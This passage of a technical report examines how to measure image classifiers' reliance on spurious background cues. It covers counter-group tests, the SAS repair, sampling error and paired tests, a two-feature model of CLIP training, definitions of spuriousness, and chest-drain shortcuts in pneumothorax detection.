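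Tian and colleagues write on their project page that the counter group serves "to directly measure reliance on spurious cues". They also take the narrower gap as confirmation that SAS suppresses shortcuts and does more than add training data. The counter-group results cannot settle the second claim, since extra data of any kind might help on unusual pictures. A separate test of generalisation to new classes addresses it better. Three adaptation methods averaged 72.94% without extra images, 73.53% with 16 generated images of each class itself, 74.34% with 16 additional real ones, and 76.36% with generated images of the cues. This is good evidence that the content of the extra images matters, although the experiment did not use counter groups.

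Tian and colleagues also tested a simpler repair, which only deletes the names of cues from the attribute lists used in training. On each of four datasets, they trained on half of the classes (base classes) and tested on both those and the remaining ones (new classes). For CPL, average accuracy on the new classes rose from 65.30% to 67.66% on the full test sets and from 45.86% to 53.54% on the counter groups. For ArGue, a method that gets its attributes from a language model, it rose from 66.07% to 67.69% and from 44.70% to 52.38%. Again, the gains were much larger on the counter groups than on the full sets. Merely telling the language model to concentrate on the object removed few of the cues and improved ArGue's counter-group accuracy on new classes by only 1.25 points.

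### Using the identity as a check

The identity can also show whether published figures fit together. Accuracy on the removed images cannot exceed 100%, so the filter must have removed at least

$$p \ge \frac{A_{\text{test}} - A_{\text{counter}}}{100 - A_{\text{counter}}}$$

For unrepaired TCP on OxfordPets, the minimum share of removed images is 16.27 / 27.16, or about 60%. The reported cue share for the dataset is 73.54%, which is above this minimum and implies a plausible accuracy of 95.0% on the removed images. The other figures in the table pass more easily. The highest minimum is 28.5% on ImageNet and 23.4% on FGVCAircraft, where the reported shares are 62.48% and 47.97%. This check is loose, so passing it does not prove that the shares apply to the counter groups.

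Some of the base-and-new results fail this check. On the base classes of Flowers102, a dataset of flower species, ArGue scores 98.62% on the full test set and 72.26% on the counter group, so its error rates are 1.38% and 27.74%. Even if all its errors fell in the counter group, that group could contain at most 5% of the images. The filter would therefore have had to remove at least 95% of them, but the reported cue share for Flowers102 is 63.50%.

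The new classes do not account for the difference. CPL's results on them imply that the filter removed at least 50% of their images. For the overall share to be 63.50%, the base classes would have to contain less than 30% of the test images, although they are half of the classes. The counter group may have come from a stricter filter than the one behind the reported shares, or the accuracies may be averages over classes, to which the bound does not strictly apply. The figures may also contain an error. The number of images in each counter group would help to narrow down the explanation.

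Elsewhere in the paper, CLIP scores 90.41% on OxfordPets without any adaptation, slightly higher than all six of the table's full-set results for that dataset. Tian and colleagues do not explain why 16 labelled images per class failed to help. The two experiments may have used different test images or settings.

### How a gap can shrink for a bad reason

With SAS, PromptSRC gained 5.08 points on the FGVCAircraft counter group but lost 0.18 on the full test set. The full set consists of the counter group and the removed images, so accuracy on the removed images must have fallen. The same is true of CPL on OxfordPets, which gained 3.54 points on the counter group and lost 0.20 overall.

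The reported cue shares give a rough estimate of how much accuracy fell on images with a cue. If 47.97% of the FGVCAircraft test images had a cue, PromptSRC's accuracy on those images fell from 59.6% to 53.8%. The difference between images with and without a cue shrank by 11.0 points, and more than half of that came from the lower accuracy on images with a cue. The same calculation gives a loss on images with a cue in all nine comparisons. The loss is less than 0.2 points for PromptSRC and TCP on OxfordPets, and between 3.3 and 5.9 points on FGVCAircraft. Seven of the nine results depend on the reported shares being right. For PromptSRC on ImageNet, for example, the loss would become a gain if the counter group made up less than 25% of the test images instead of the implied 37.5%.

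A model that stops using a cue will lose some accuracy on images where the cue would have helped. This loss narrows the gap, so it looks like an improvement when the gap is the only measure, and even a classifier that guesses at random would score perfectly because it has no gap.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the pictures the model will be used on. On the estimates above, SAS lowers PromptSRC's accuracy by 5.9 points on aircraft pictures with a cue and raises it by 5.1 points on those without, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of the pictures lack the cue. Readers can make this calculation if a paper reports accuracy on the removed images as well as on the counter group.

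### One list of cues for the repair and the test

The cue lists from Spurious Attribute Probing determine both which cues SAS trains the model to disregard and which test images the filter removes. Although the training and test photographs are separate, the test is circular because it checks the repair only against the same listed cues that SAS used.

If the list of spurious cues for the mountain bike omits riders in helmets, who appear in many of the photographs, a repaired model might rely less on trees and more on helmets. Pictures with riders stay in the counter group as long as they show none of the listed cues, and the model will do well on them. The gap then shrinks even though the model has only replaced one spurious cue with another. The opposite mistake can also go unnoticed. If the list wrongly includes handlebars, the repair trains the model to ignore part of the bicycle, and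 the filter removes the pictures that would have revealed the damage.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that testing a repaired model against known shortcuts does not show that it uses meaningful features. It adds that removing those shortcuts can push a model towards others.

Even without such a shift, a partial repair can do harm. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows this in a simplified linear model, where the object and each cue push the prediction towards the right or wrong class with a fixed strength. The model is correct if the total is positive. Suppose the object has strength 1.0, cue A 1.0 and cue B 1.5. On pictures where A points to the right class and B to the wrong one, the total is 1.0 + 1.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the model is correct. A repair that removes the influence of A leaves nothing to offset B except the object,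 so the total falls to 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the model is wrong.

Alavi proves that, in this model, extending a repair to more cues never lowers accuracy on the worst combination of cues, although it can lower accuracy on particular combinations. In simulations, the predicted direction of change was right in 99.4% of 19,200 comparisons. An evaluator who knows only about cue A would not separate the pictures by cue B, and could easily miss a drop in accuracy on some combinations. Alavi also derives a guarantee for repaired models, which requires data and an audit that the search for cues never used and covers only the tested cues.

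An independent list of cues would make the counter-group test more informative. For ImageNet, this could be the human-annotated list by Wang, Moayeri and colleagues. Both lists will contain obvious cues such as snow, so the useful test is on cues that appear only on the independent list. If SAS also narrows the gap for those, it has probably made the model less dependent on surroundings in general. If it narrows the gap only for its own cues, the benefit is specific to them. However, the independent list has no cues for most classes. It would take less work to use half of each class's cues for the repair and the other half to build the counter group.

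Tian and colleagues have some evidence that avoids the circularity. They tested SAS on four datasets whose makers had already divided the images into groups, including Waterbirds, which labels each bird by habitat and background. Each model was scored on the group where it did worst, and SAS scored higher than the competing repairs on three of the four datasets. On Waterbirds it reached 89.7%, compared with 88.7% for the next best and 65.9% for a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors.

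### Sampling error

Accuracy on a counter group is less precise than accuracy on the full test set, because there are fewer images. For accuracy $A$ on $m$ images, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(A) = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{m}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side. With 100 images and an accuracy of 60%, the interval is roughly 50% to 70%. Halving its width takes four times as many images.

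Tian and colleagues give no error bars for their main counter-group results, so the precision has to be estimated. The usual test sets have 50,000 images for ImageNet, about 3,700 for OxfordPets and about 3,300 for FGVCAircraft. If the reported cue shares apply to these test sets, the counter groups have about 18,800, 970 and 1,700 images, and PromptSRC's accuracy on them has standard errors of about 0.4, 1.4 and 1.0 percentage points.

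The error of the gap itself needs some care, because the counter group is part of the full test set and the two accuracies are not independent. The removed images and the counter group do not overlap, so the identity gives the right formula for a given $p$:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\text{full-set gap}) = p\,\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}(A_{\text{cue}})^2 + \mathrm{SE}(A_{\text{counter}})^2}$$

For PromptSRC on OxfordPets this is about 1.1 points. The gap is 13.43 points, which is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of test images. The improvements from SAS are smaller, so sampling error matters more for them.

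Averaging over three training runs does not solve this, because every run uses the same test images. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, found a related mistake in the standard confidence intervals for few-shot learning. Researchers usually draw many small tasks from one pool of images, and the same images appear in several tasks. The intervals account for randomness in how the tasks are drawn but not in the images themselves, and they are often much too narrow.

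Choosing the largest of many gaps, as Hosseini and colleagues do for each class, also overstates its size. Suppose 20 candidate cues have no effect, the groups with and without each cue have 50 images each, and accuracy is 90% throughout. Each gap then has a standard error of 6 points, and if the estimates are independent, the largest of the 20 will average about 11 points. Hosseini and colleagues therefore compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that the effects they found were larger than chance would produce.

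### Comparing methods on the same images

SAS improved PromptSRC by 3.09 points on the OxfordPets counter group, which is about 30 images if the group has 970. Both versions of the model classified the same images, and many of these are easy for both or hard for both, so they contribute nothing to the difference. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of images ignores this and gives the difference a standard error of 1.9 points, large enough that the improvement could easily be chance.

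A paired comparison looks only at the images where one version is right and the other wrong. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends McNemar's test for this, a method from 1947. If $b$ images are right only with the repair and $c$ only without it, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the repair corrected 49 images and spoiled 19. The net gain is 30 and the statistic is 13.2, which is strong evidence of an improvement. If it corrected 112 and spoiled 82, the net gain is still 30 but the statistic is 4.6, only just past the threshold. The published accuracies are the same in both cases, so readers cannot tell how strong the evidence is.

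*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the same recommendation for tests of language models and calls the added precision "free", since it needs no new data. The gain in precision depends on how often the two models agree. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) uses this agreement rate and the size of the test set to calculate the smallest improvement a test can reliably detect. The usual standard is an 80% chance of a significant result. By that standard, the smallest detectable improvement with 970 images is about 2.4 points if the models differ in correctness on 7% of images, and about 4.0 points if they differ on 20%.

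Pairing makes a comparison of two methods' gaps more precise. The researcher pairs the methods' results on the removed images and on the counter group separately, then combines the two differences. This requires a record of which images each method got right, which researchers could publish with the list of images in the counter group. Pairing does not make a single model's gap more precise, because the images with and without the cue are different photographs.

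## Why accuracy falls when the cue is missing

When a photograph lacks the usual cue, a classifier loses evidence that normally helps it, and whatever appears in the cue's place may mislead it. A small mathematical model separates these two effects. Photographs without the cue may also be harder for other reasons, but the model leaves this out because its images differ only in the cue.

### A model with two features

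Suppose a classifier must separate polar bears ($y = +1$) from some other animal ($y = -1$), and it reduces every photograph to two numbers. The core feature $c$ describes the animal, and the cue $s$ describes the background. Both are normally distributed with variance 1, but $c$ has mean $y$ and $s$ has mean $my$, where the constant $m$ sets how the background relates to the class. When $m = 1$, the cue is as helpful as the core feature. When $m = 0$, the cue is absent, meaning that $s$ still has a value but it is unrelated to the class. When $m = -1$, the cue is contradictory and points to the wrong class.

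The classifier adds the two numbers, giving the cue a weight $w$, and answers "polar bear" if $c + ws$ is positive. For a picture of a polar bear, this sum has mean $1 + wm$ and variance $1 + w^2$. The classifier is right when the sum is above zero, which happens with probability

$$A = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1 + wm}{\sqrt{1 + w^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. By symmetry, the accuracy is the same for the other class. The table gives it in per cent for four weights, with the common-group gap (helpful minus absent) in percentage points.

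| Weight on the cue | Helpful cue | Absent cue | Contradictory cue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 91.0 | 81.4 | 67.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 92.1 | 76.0 | 50.0 | 16 |
| 2 | 91.0 | 67.3 | 32.7 | 24 |

If every training image has a helpful cue, a weight of 1 on the cue gives the highest accuracy, so ordinary training tends towards that weight. A classifier with this weight scores 92.1% on images like its training images, 76.0% when the cue is absent, and 50.0%, which is chance, when the cue points to the wrong class.

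The rows for weights of 0.5 and 2 show why counter groups are worth building. Both classifiers score 91.0% when the cue is helpful, so a test set with only helpful cues does not distinguish between them. Without the cue, the classifier with a weight of 0.5 is 14 percentage points more accurate.

### A gap that costs nothing

With a weight of 1, losing the cue lowers accuracy for two reasons. The helpful term $wm$ disappears from the numerator, and the term $w^2$ stays in the denominator because the classifier still adds a background number that is now only noise.

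A better classifier would avoid the noise by detecting when the cue is missing, perhaps from the presence of grass, and then using only the animal. It would score 92.1% with the cue and 84.1% without it, a gap of 8 points, and no other rule does better on either group. A classifier that always ignores the background has no gap, but it is 8 points less accurate on images with the cue and no more accurate on the rest, so ranking the two by gap would favour the worse classifier.

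The simple classifier's 16-point gap therefore has two roughly equal parts. About 8 points are a real benefit of the cue, which even the best classifier loses when the cue is missing. The other 8 are harm from relying on the cue, because without it the classifier does worse than if it had never used it.

To separate these parts of the gap in practice, researchers need the counter-group accuracy of a comparable classifier that does not use the cue, which is 84.1% in the model. They rarely have such a classifier. The closest substitute so far is a classifier repaired with SAS. Its higher counter-group accuracy suggests that some of the original gap was damage, unless the gain came only from the extra training images.

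Even real damage on the counter group can be worth accepting if the cue helps often enough elsewhere. With a weight of 1, using the cue gives higher overall accuracy than ignoring it when the share $h$ of images with a helpful cue satisfies

$$h > \frac{84.1 - 76.0}{92.1 - 76.0} \approx 50\%$$

provided that the cue is absent from the rest. If the cue is contradictory in the rest, the share has to exceed 81%, because each contradictory image costs much more.

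With a smaller weight, fewer images need to have the cue for it to improve overall accuracy. The break-even share for absent cues is 71% at a weight of 2 and 28% at a weight of 0.5, and it approaches zero as the weight does. For a small $w$, the benefit on images with the cue grows in proportion to $w$, while the loss on images without it grows only with $w^2$. A classifier trained for overall accuracy should therefore give some weight to any cue that is sometimes helpful and otherwise absent. If the other images have a contradictory cue instead, a positive weight can improve overall accuracy only if helpful cues are in the majority.

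### Does CLIP's training favour the cue?

In a real model, training determines $w$. Wang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why CLIP's training would produce a large $w$. In their version of the model, every training image contains a cue, which agrees with the class with probability $p$ and otherwise points to the other class. The core feature has mean $y$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the cue has an average size of $\mu$. They use linear image and text encoders and replace CLIP's loss with a simplified linear one.

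The theorem assumes that the agreement is nearly perfect ($p$ close to 1), that the core feature varies more than the cue, and that the data have at least about as many dimensions as there are training pairs. It also assumes a cue stronger than the core feature:

$$\mu \ge \frac{\sigma^2 + 2}{2}$$

When the core feature has variance 1, the cue has to be at least 1.5 times as strong. Wang and colleagues have in mind a cue such as a background that fills much of the picture. Under these conditions, with enough training data, the trained model misclassifies at least about half of the images where the cue contradicts the class.

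The proof contains a slip. After training, the model scores an image by a weighted sum of the two features, and by the paper's own definitions the weights should be

$$(1 + \sigma^2)\,c + \mu(2p - 1)\,s$$

but the proof has $2\mu p - 1$ as the weight of the cue, which is correct only if $\mu = 1$. Fortunately the conclusion survives. With $p$ close to 1, the average score on a contradictory image of class +1 is $(1 + \sigma^2) - \mu^2$. The assumption about the cue's strength makes $\mu^2$ at least $1 + \sigma^2 + \sigma^4/4$, so the average is negative and the model is usually wrong.

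Wang and colleagues took this set-up from *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (2023), in which Xue, Joshi and colleagues used it to argue the opposite. In the 2023 paper, the cue is only as strong as the core feature ($\mu = 1$) and hardly varies from image to image. With $\sigma = 1$, the trained model correctly classifies 69% of contradictory images. When the cue agrees with the class half the time, it correctly classifies at least 81% of all images, close to the maximum of about 84% possible with the core feature alone. For ordinary supervised training on such data, Xue, Joshi and colleagues cite a result that accuracy is at most two-thirds overall and one-third on contradictory images.

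The two results are compatible because the cue differs in strength between them. The next table gives accuracies, in per cent, for three cue strengths using the corrected weights. In all three cases, $\sigma = 1$, the correlation is nearly perfect, and the cue has almost no variation of its own.

| Strength of the cue | Helpful cue | Absent cue | Contradictory cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.3 | 84.1 | 69.1 |
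| 1.5 | 98.3 | 84.1 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 99.9 | 84.1 | 15.9 |

The theorem concerns images where the cue contradicts the label (the last column), whereas a filtered test set contains images where the cue is missing (the middle column). The model with the strongest cue misclassifies 84% of contradictory images, but when the cue is missing it does exactly as well as a classifier that uses only the core feature. Its accuracy is still nearly 16 points lower than when the cue is present, entirely because it loses the cue's help. In this version, a missing cue adds no noise because it contributes zero instead of a random number. How much accuracy falls therefore depends on what replaces the cue, and the theorem makes no assumption about that.

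Real counter groups probably contain both images with a neutral background and images with a contradictory cue. A polar bear on grass lacks snow, but the grass may also push the classifier towards another animal. This report calls images with a contradictory cue a conflict group. A filter that only excludes snow does not separate them from images with a neutral background.

Wang and colleagues' theorem that CLIP will fail to match objects reliably to captions assumes a strong cue. They claim more than this when they write that CLIP will fail once "any of the background features" is spuriously correlated with the caption. A weak cue leads to Xue and colleagues' more favourable result.

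### Captions and coloured backgrounds

What the captions mention also affects the weight of the cue. Some mismatched pairs in CLIP's training combine an image and a caption from the same class, such as a photo of one cow and a caption for another. Telling the two cows apart requires details about them, so training gives more weight to features that vary within a class. Xue and colleagues show that this protects the model only if the captions mention those details. In their model with $\mu = \sigma = 1$, detailed captions give the cue half the weight of the core feature. If the captions just say "cow", the weights are equal and accuracy on contradictory images falls from 69% to 50%.

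Experiments showed a similar pattern. On handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, models trained on image-caption pairs were more robust than supervised models only when the captions described the digits specifically enough. Detail about the colours made little difference. For models trained on real photographs, replacing the captions with bare class labels also reduced robustness.

Wang and colleagues tested their theorem on ColoredCOCO, a dataset they built from nine classes of COCO objects on coloured backgrounds. In training, each class appeared on its own colour 80% of the time and on one of ten random colours otherwise. In the shifted test images, each class appeared on the colours of the other eight. They fine-tuned (continued training) CLIP models on the training images, with captions that named either the object alone or both the object and the background colour.

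Before fine-tuning, one model, ViT-B/16, scored 73.1% on images with the training colours and 71.2% on images with switched colours. Fine-tuning with object-only captions raised accuracy on the training colours to 97.9% but lowered it on the switched colours to 21.0%. Accuracy on the switched colours fell to 1.7% with captions that also named the colour, and to 1.3% with ordinary supervised training. A second model, with a different architecture, scored between 0.2% and 5.3% on the switched colours after the three kinds of training.

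Random guessing among nine classes would score 11%. All but one of the fine-tuned models scored much lower, so the colour was leading them to the wrong class, not just leaving them unable to recognise the objects. This is strong evidence that training with CLIP's objective can teach a model to rely on a cue. The original models lost less than 2 points, which confirms that the problem can arise in fine-tuning.

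The experiment is weaker evidence for the theorem, though. Captions for the same object differed only in the colour they named, and Xue and colleagues' theory predicts poor robustness from such captions. Wang and colleagues also chose their training settings by accuracy on the familiar colours, which favours models that use colour. They tested one other explanation, that CLIP's text encoder had represented the captions inaccurately, by replacing the encoder with an exact encoding of digit and colour in an experiment on coloured digits. Training with CLIP's objective still worked about as well as supervised training.

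As in the theorem, every switched background is contradictory. Testing the effect of a missing cue would require a background associated with no class, such as plain grey, and the published results do not include one.

### Which correlations are spurious?

Calling the fall in accuracy a fault assumes that the classifier should not have used the cue, and researchers disagree about why it should not have. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, analysed 287 machine-learning papers and recorded the reasons given for objecting to a correlation. The most common, in 44% of papers, was that the correlation fails to hold in new data. Next were irrelevance to the task (36%), social or ethical harm (28%) and the fact that a person would not use the correlation (18%). Some papers gave several reasons. Only 4% used the statistical definition, in which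 a correlation is spurious if it is not causal.

Most cue lists count a feature as spurious if it is "not part of the object", which is a version of irrelevance. This definition is easy to apply, and it counts both the water around a fireboat and the snow around a polar bear as cues. But it depends on which labels are in the list. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding up a tench, a kind of fish. ImageNet has a label for the tench but none for "angler" or "person", so the man counts as background even though he fills much of the picture. If the list included one of those labels, he could be the object. The definition fits CLIP's training especially badly, because a caption may well be "a polar bear on snow", which makes the snow part of the right answer.

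Other researchers, including Ye and colleagues in their survey, call a cue spurious if its link with the class changes between settings. (The survey's formal definition calls the attribute "non-predictive" of the class, which can't be right for snow around polar bears.) By this test, the water around a fireboat is barely spurious, if at all, because nearly every fireboat in every country is afloat. The snow is harder to classify. Its correlation with polar bears is strong in photographs from the Arctic in winter and weak in those from zoos, so the answer depends on which settings matter.

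Bell and Wang point out that papers rarely name those settings. No correlation holds in every possible collection of images, so requiring stability everywhere would make every correlation spurious, including the one between a polar bear and its fur. When the intended settings are stated, I think instability is the most useful of these definitions for evaluation, because it ties the fault to a failure that can occur in use. For example, an app that identifies zoo animals should not need snow in the image, but an aerial survey of Arctic wildlife loses little by using snow as a cue.

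The causal definition gives different results again. On a common view, a correlation is causal if changing one thing changes the other. Replacing the snow with grass does not turn the bear into another animal, so the correlation between snow and polar bears is not causal by this definition. Snow can still be useful evidence. Bell and Wang give the example of bright nights and large tides, which go together because both depend on the phase of the moon. The brightness of the night could predict the tide fairly well even though neither causes the other, and the relationship will last as long as the moon does. Snow and polar bears are similarly connected through the Arctic climate.

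A cue can mislead a classifier even when the class causes it. Neuhaus and colleagues describe the jet of water as a spurious feature that fireboats share with fountains. If more training images show jets with fireboats than with fountains, a classifier may label a fountain "fireboat". *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a benchmark for spurious correlations, requires that a spurious feature does not cause the class to appear "nor vice versa". The jet would not count as spurious under this definition, because the fireboat causes it. The harbour water around the boat would count, because it is there with or without the boat, even though it will seldom lead to wrong answers.

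### Context as evidence

People also use the surroundings to recognise things, as *Spawrious* and Neuhaus et al. both acknowledge. This is sensible when the object is small or blurred. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of polar bear photographs and 20% of white dog photographs show snow. Suppose also that the two animals are equally common in the collection, and that a distant white shape looks equally like either. The odds are then 4.5 to 1 in favour of the bear if the photograph shows snow, and 8 to 1 in favour of the dog if it doesn't.

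Anyone who follows these odds will be right as often as possible on such shapes, as long as the frequencies hold. On a counter group, they will get every indistinct polar bear wrong, because every bear in it is on grass or another background without snow. These errors come from a policy that is good overall. A classifier that guessed without using the cue would do better on this group but worse overall.

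If the animal's own features in a clear photograph favour a polar bear by 99 to 1, the lack of snow reduces the odds to about 12 to 1, and a polar bear is still much the more likely answer. A model that uses context sensibly should therefore lose accuracy mainly on unclear pictures. An evaluator could check this by having people rate how visible the object is, without seeing the model's answers, and then comparing how much accuracy falls without the cue on clear and unclear images.

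By this standard, the drop in accuracy that Wang and colleagues found for polar bears looks like a real fault. The team removed photographs in which the animal was largely hidden or did not fill most of the picture, and accuracy was still 26.71 points lower on grass. A model that could recognize clearly visible bears and gave the background appropriate weight should not have lost that much accuracy, unless the two sets of photographs differ in other ways.

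Counter groups cannot detect some faults. For example, Neuhaus and colleagues found networks that label a bird feeder "hummingbird" even when there are bees on it. Suppose a classifier gives that label whenever it sees either the bird or a feeder. On a counter group of hummingbirds without feeders, it would score 100% and show no accuracy gap, because every picture contains a hummingbird. Finding the fault requires pictures of feeders without hummingbirds.

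## Whether the remaining images are harder for other reasons

A gap in accuracy between images with and without the cue is evidence of reliance only if three conditions hold. The gap must be larger than chance would produce, the filter must have sorted the images correctly, and the two groups must be alike in everything else that affects accuracy. If all three hold, the missing cue caused the drop, so the classifier relies on that cue.

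Confidence intervals account for chance, and checking a sample by hand reveals detector errors. It is much harder to show that the two sets of images differ only in the cue, because nobody assigned snow or sky to the photographs at random. Photographers found the objects in particular places, and the place often also determined the distance, angle and light.

### Cue effect and composition effect

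Let $A^{*}_{\text{cue}}$ be the accuracy that the classifier would have on the images with the cue if the cue vanished from them and nothing else changed. Adding and subtracting this number splits the difference between images with and without the cue into two parts:

$$A_{\text{cue}} - A_{\text{counter}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{cue}} - A^{*}_{\text{cue}})}_{\text{cue effect}} + \underbrace{(A^{*}_{\text{cue}} - A_{\text{counter}})}_{\text{composition effect}}$$

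The cue effect is what the cue contributes on the images that have it. The composition effect is the difference that the two sets would show if neither had the cue. The split is always exact, but classifying the two sets does not reveal $A^{*}_{\text{cue}}$, because no photograph exists both with and without its cue. (Editing the photographs can approximate it.)

Suppose the class is the mountain bike and the cue is a forest track. Bikes on tracks are mostly in clear view, while bikes in garages and shops are often behind other objects. Suppose also that the track adds 8 percentage points to accuracy, whether the bike is in clear view or partly blocked.

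| View of the bike | Share of images with a track | Share of images without | Accuracy with a track | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 20% | 94% | 86% |
| Partly hidden | 20% | 80% | 74% | 66% |
| All images | 100% | 100% | 90% | 70% |

If the tracks were removed from the pictures that have them, accuracy on those pictures would be 0.8 × 86 + 0.2 × 66 = 82%. The cue therefore accounts for 8 of the 20 points between the two sets, and the other 12 arise because the counter group has more hidden bikes. The full-set gap likewise combines both effects. If 60% of the test images show a track, that gap is 12 points, of which 4.8 come from the cue.

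The composition effect can also be negative. If every bike without a track were in clear view, accuracy on the counter group would be 86% and the difference would be only 4 points, although the cue effect would still be 8 points. A small difference therefore does not prove that a classifier ignores the cue.

### What else may differ

Radiologists routinely record the size, type and position of what they find, so medical images are well suited to measuring how such factors affect a classifier. Whether these factors widen or narrow a gap depends on the class and the cue.

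Differences in object size can lower or raise the gap. Removing images with sky tends to leave larger aeroplanes, which lowers it. Fingers appear in close views of sticking plasters, so the plasters in images without fingers may be smaller, which raises it. Size matters a great deal in detecting a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking between the lung and the chest wall. *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-5 for Detecting Pediatric Pneumothorax on Chest Radiographs* reports that the model found 18–22% of small ones and 75–79% of large ones under one size standard, and 41–46% and 85–88% under another.

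Unusual poses would tend to widen the gap. An aeroplane without sky behind it is probably on the ground or in a hangar, and the photographer may have stood close to one wing. The patient's position matters in X-rays too. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* cites an earlier finding that one system did worse when patients lay on their backs than when they were upright.

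The cue itself sometimes hides part of the object, as deep snow hides a bear's paws. Removing those pictures makes the test easier and narrows the gap, unless whatever replaces the cue hides just as much, as tall grass may. Wang and colleagues removed photographs of largely hidden animals from CounterAnimal, which limits this effect but does not rule out smaller differences in visibility.

Lighting could also make the remaining images either harder or easier. Sky, snow and sea mostly appear in daylight, so the pictures without them include more dim interiors, which would widen the gap. But a white bear contrasts little with snow, so its outline may be clearer on grass. Networks can also respond to differences in how an image was taken that people cannot see. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) found that networks learned to tell apart breast magnetic resonance imaging (MRI)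 scans taken at two field strengths, which look the same to people, when field strength was correlated with the diagnosis in the training data.

Rare subtypes of a class are likely to appear in unusual surroundings and to be harder to recognise, which widens the gap. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network that detected 98.1% of hip fractures. It detected 91.1% of fractures of the cervical subtype, which made up 13% of cases, and 90.0% of fractures that a radiologist had marked as subtle. Rarity alone may matter less, since the network detected 95.7% of an even rarer subtype, though that figure is imprecise because there were only 29 cases.

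Wrong labels probably widen the gap, because a filter that removes images with the cue concentrates them in the counter group. For example, a brown bear that an annotator labelled "polar bear" is unlikely to be standing on snow. Suppose 2% of a class's images have the wrong label, none of these show the cue, and the filter removes 60% of the class's images. Wrong labels then make up 5% of the counter group. A classifier that is right on 90% of correctly labelled images, and whose predictions never match a wrong label, scores 90% on the removed images and 85.5% on the counter group. This 4.5-point gap appears even if the classifier doesn't rely on the cue at all.

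Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found poor labels and poor performance in the same group of images, in a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen abnormal X-ray higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.98 for X-rays with metal hardware and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. The dataset labelled only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, compared with 85% of the hardware cases. Degenerative disease is also subtler than a metal plate, which is another possible cause of the lower AUC.

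### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

The best-documented medical counter group consists of X-rays showing an untreated pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. A classifier that relies on the tube as a cue will do best on patients who have already been diagnosed and worse on untreated patients, whose condition can be life-threatening.

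Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled each pneumothorax image in the test set by whether it showed a drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 for all pneumothoraces, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

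The team also reports that positive calls were right 90% of the time on images with a drain and 60% of the time on images without one. This comparison is weaker evidence, because positive calls are right more often in a group where the disease is more common, even if the classifier detects the disease equally well in both groups.

One of the published figures looks doubtful. If the researchers ranked pneumothorax images with and without drains against the same negative X-rays, the overall AUC must be a weighted average of the AUCs for the two groups, 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. They put the share with drains at 80%, which would give an overall AUC of 0.91, but they reported 0.87. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used later annotations of the public test set by non-experts, which show drains in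 1,692 of 2,665 pneumothorax images, or 63%. That share gives 0.88, much closer to the reported value. The discrepancy does not remove the difference between the two groups, but it suggests that experts and careful amateurs disagree about which images show a drain.

### Are untreated cases milder?

A small pneumothorax may need only observation, so the untreated cases could be smaller and harder to see, which would widen the gap. But a working drain removes the air, so a treated pneumothorax may have shrunk by the time of the X-ray, which would narrow the gap. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did not compare the sizes of treated and untreated pneumothoraces.

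Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, recorded the size of each pneumothorax and whether the patient had a chest tube. All the patients were X-rayed lying on their backs at a Munich hospital. Among 677 X-rays showing a pneumothorax on one side, the mix of sizes was nearly the same with and without a tube.

| Widest separation of the lung from the chest wall | With a tube (507 cases) | Without a tube (170 cases) |
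|---|---|---|
| Under 1 cm | 40% | 41% |
| 1–2 cm | 32% | 27% |
| Over 2 cm | 28% | 32% |

Size therefore explains little of any gap on these X-rays. One of the team's networks still had an AUC of 0.767 for cases with a tube and 0.601 for cases without, a difference of 0.166. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a similar difference, 0.17, even though the network and the hospital were different.

A larger set of X-rays from the same hospital allows a comparison with pneumothorax size held roughly constant. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues, 2022) tested CheXNet, the design that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' network reproduces. For pneumothoraces wider than 2 cm, its AUC was 0.818 over all X-rays. It fell to 0.550, not significantly better than chance, when the researchers compared only large pneumothoraces without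 a tube with healthy controls that had one. This is a conflict group because the tube now favours the wrong answer, so the result does not measure how much accuracy would fall if the tube were merely absent. It does show that CheXNet can fail on large pneumothoraces as well as small ones.

Given the Munich figures, severity is unlikely to explain the whole of the original gap. The figures are not conclusive for ChestX-ray14, because its patients came from another hospital and were not all lying down. The three width categories also leave out much of what makes a case severe, including other illnesses visible in the same X-ray.

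### Drain studies of 2025 and 2026

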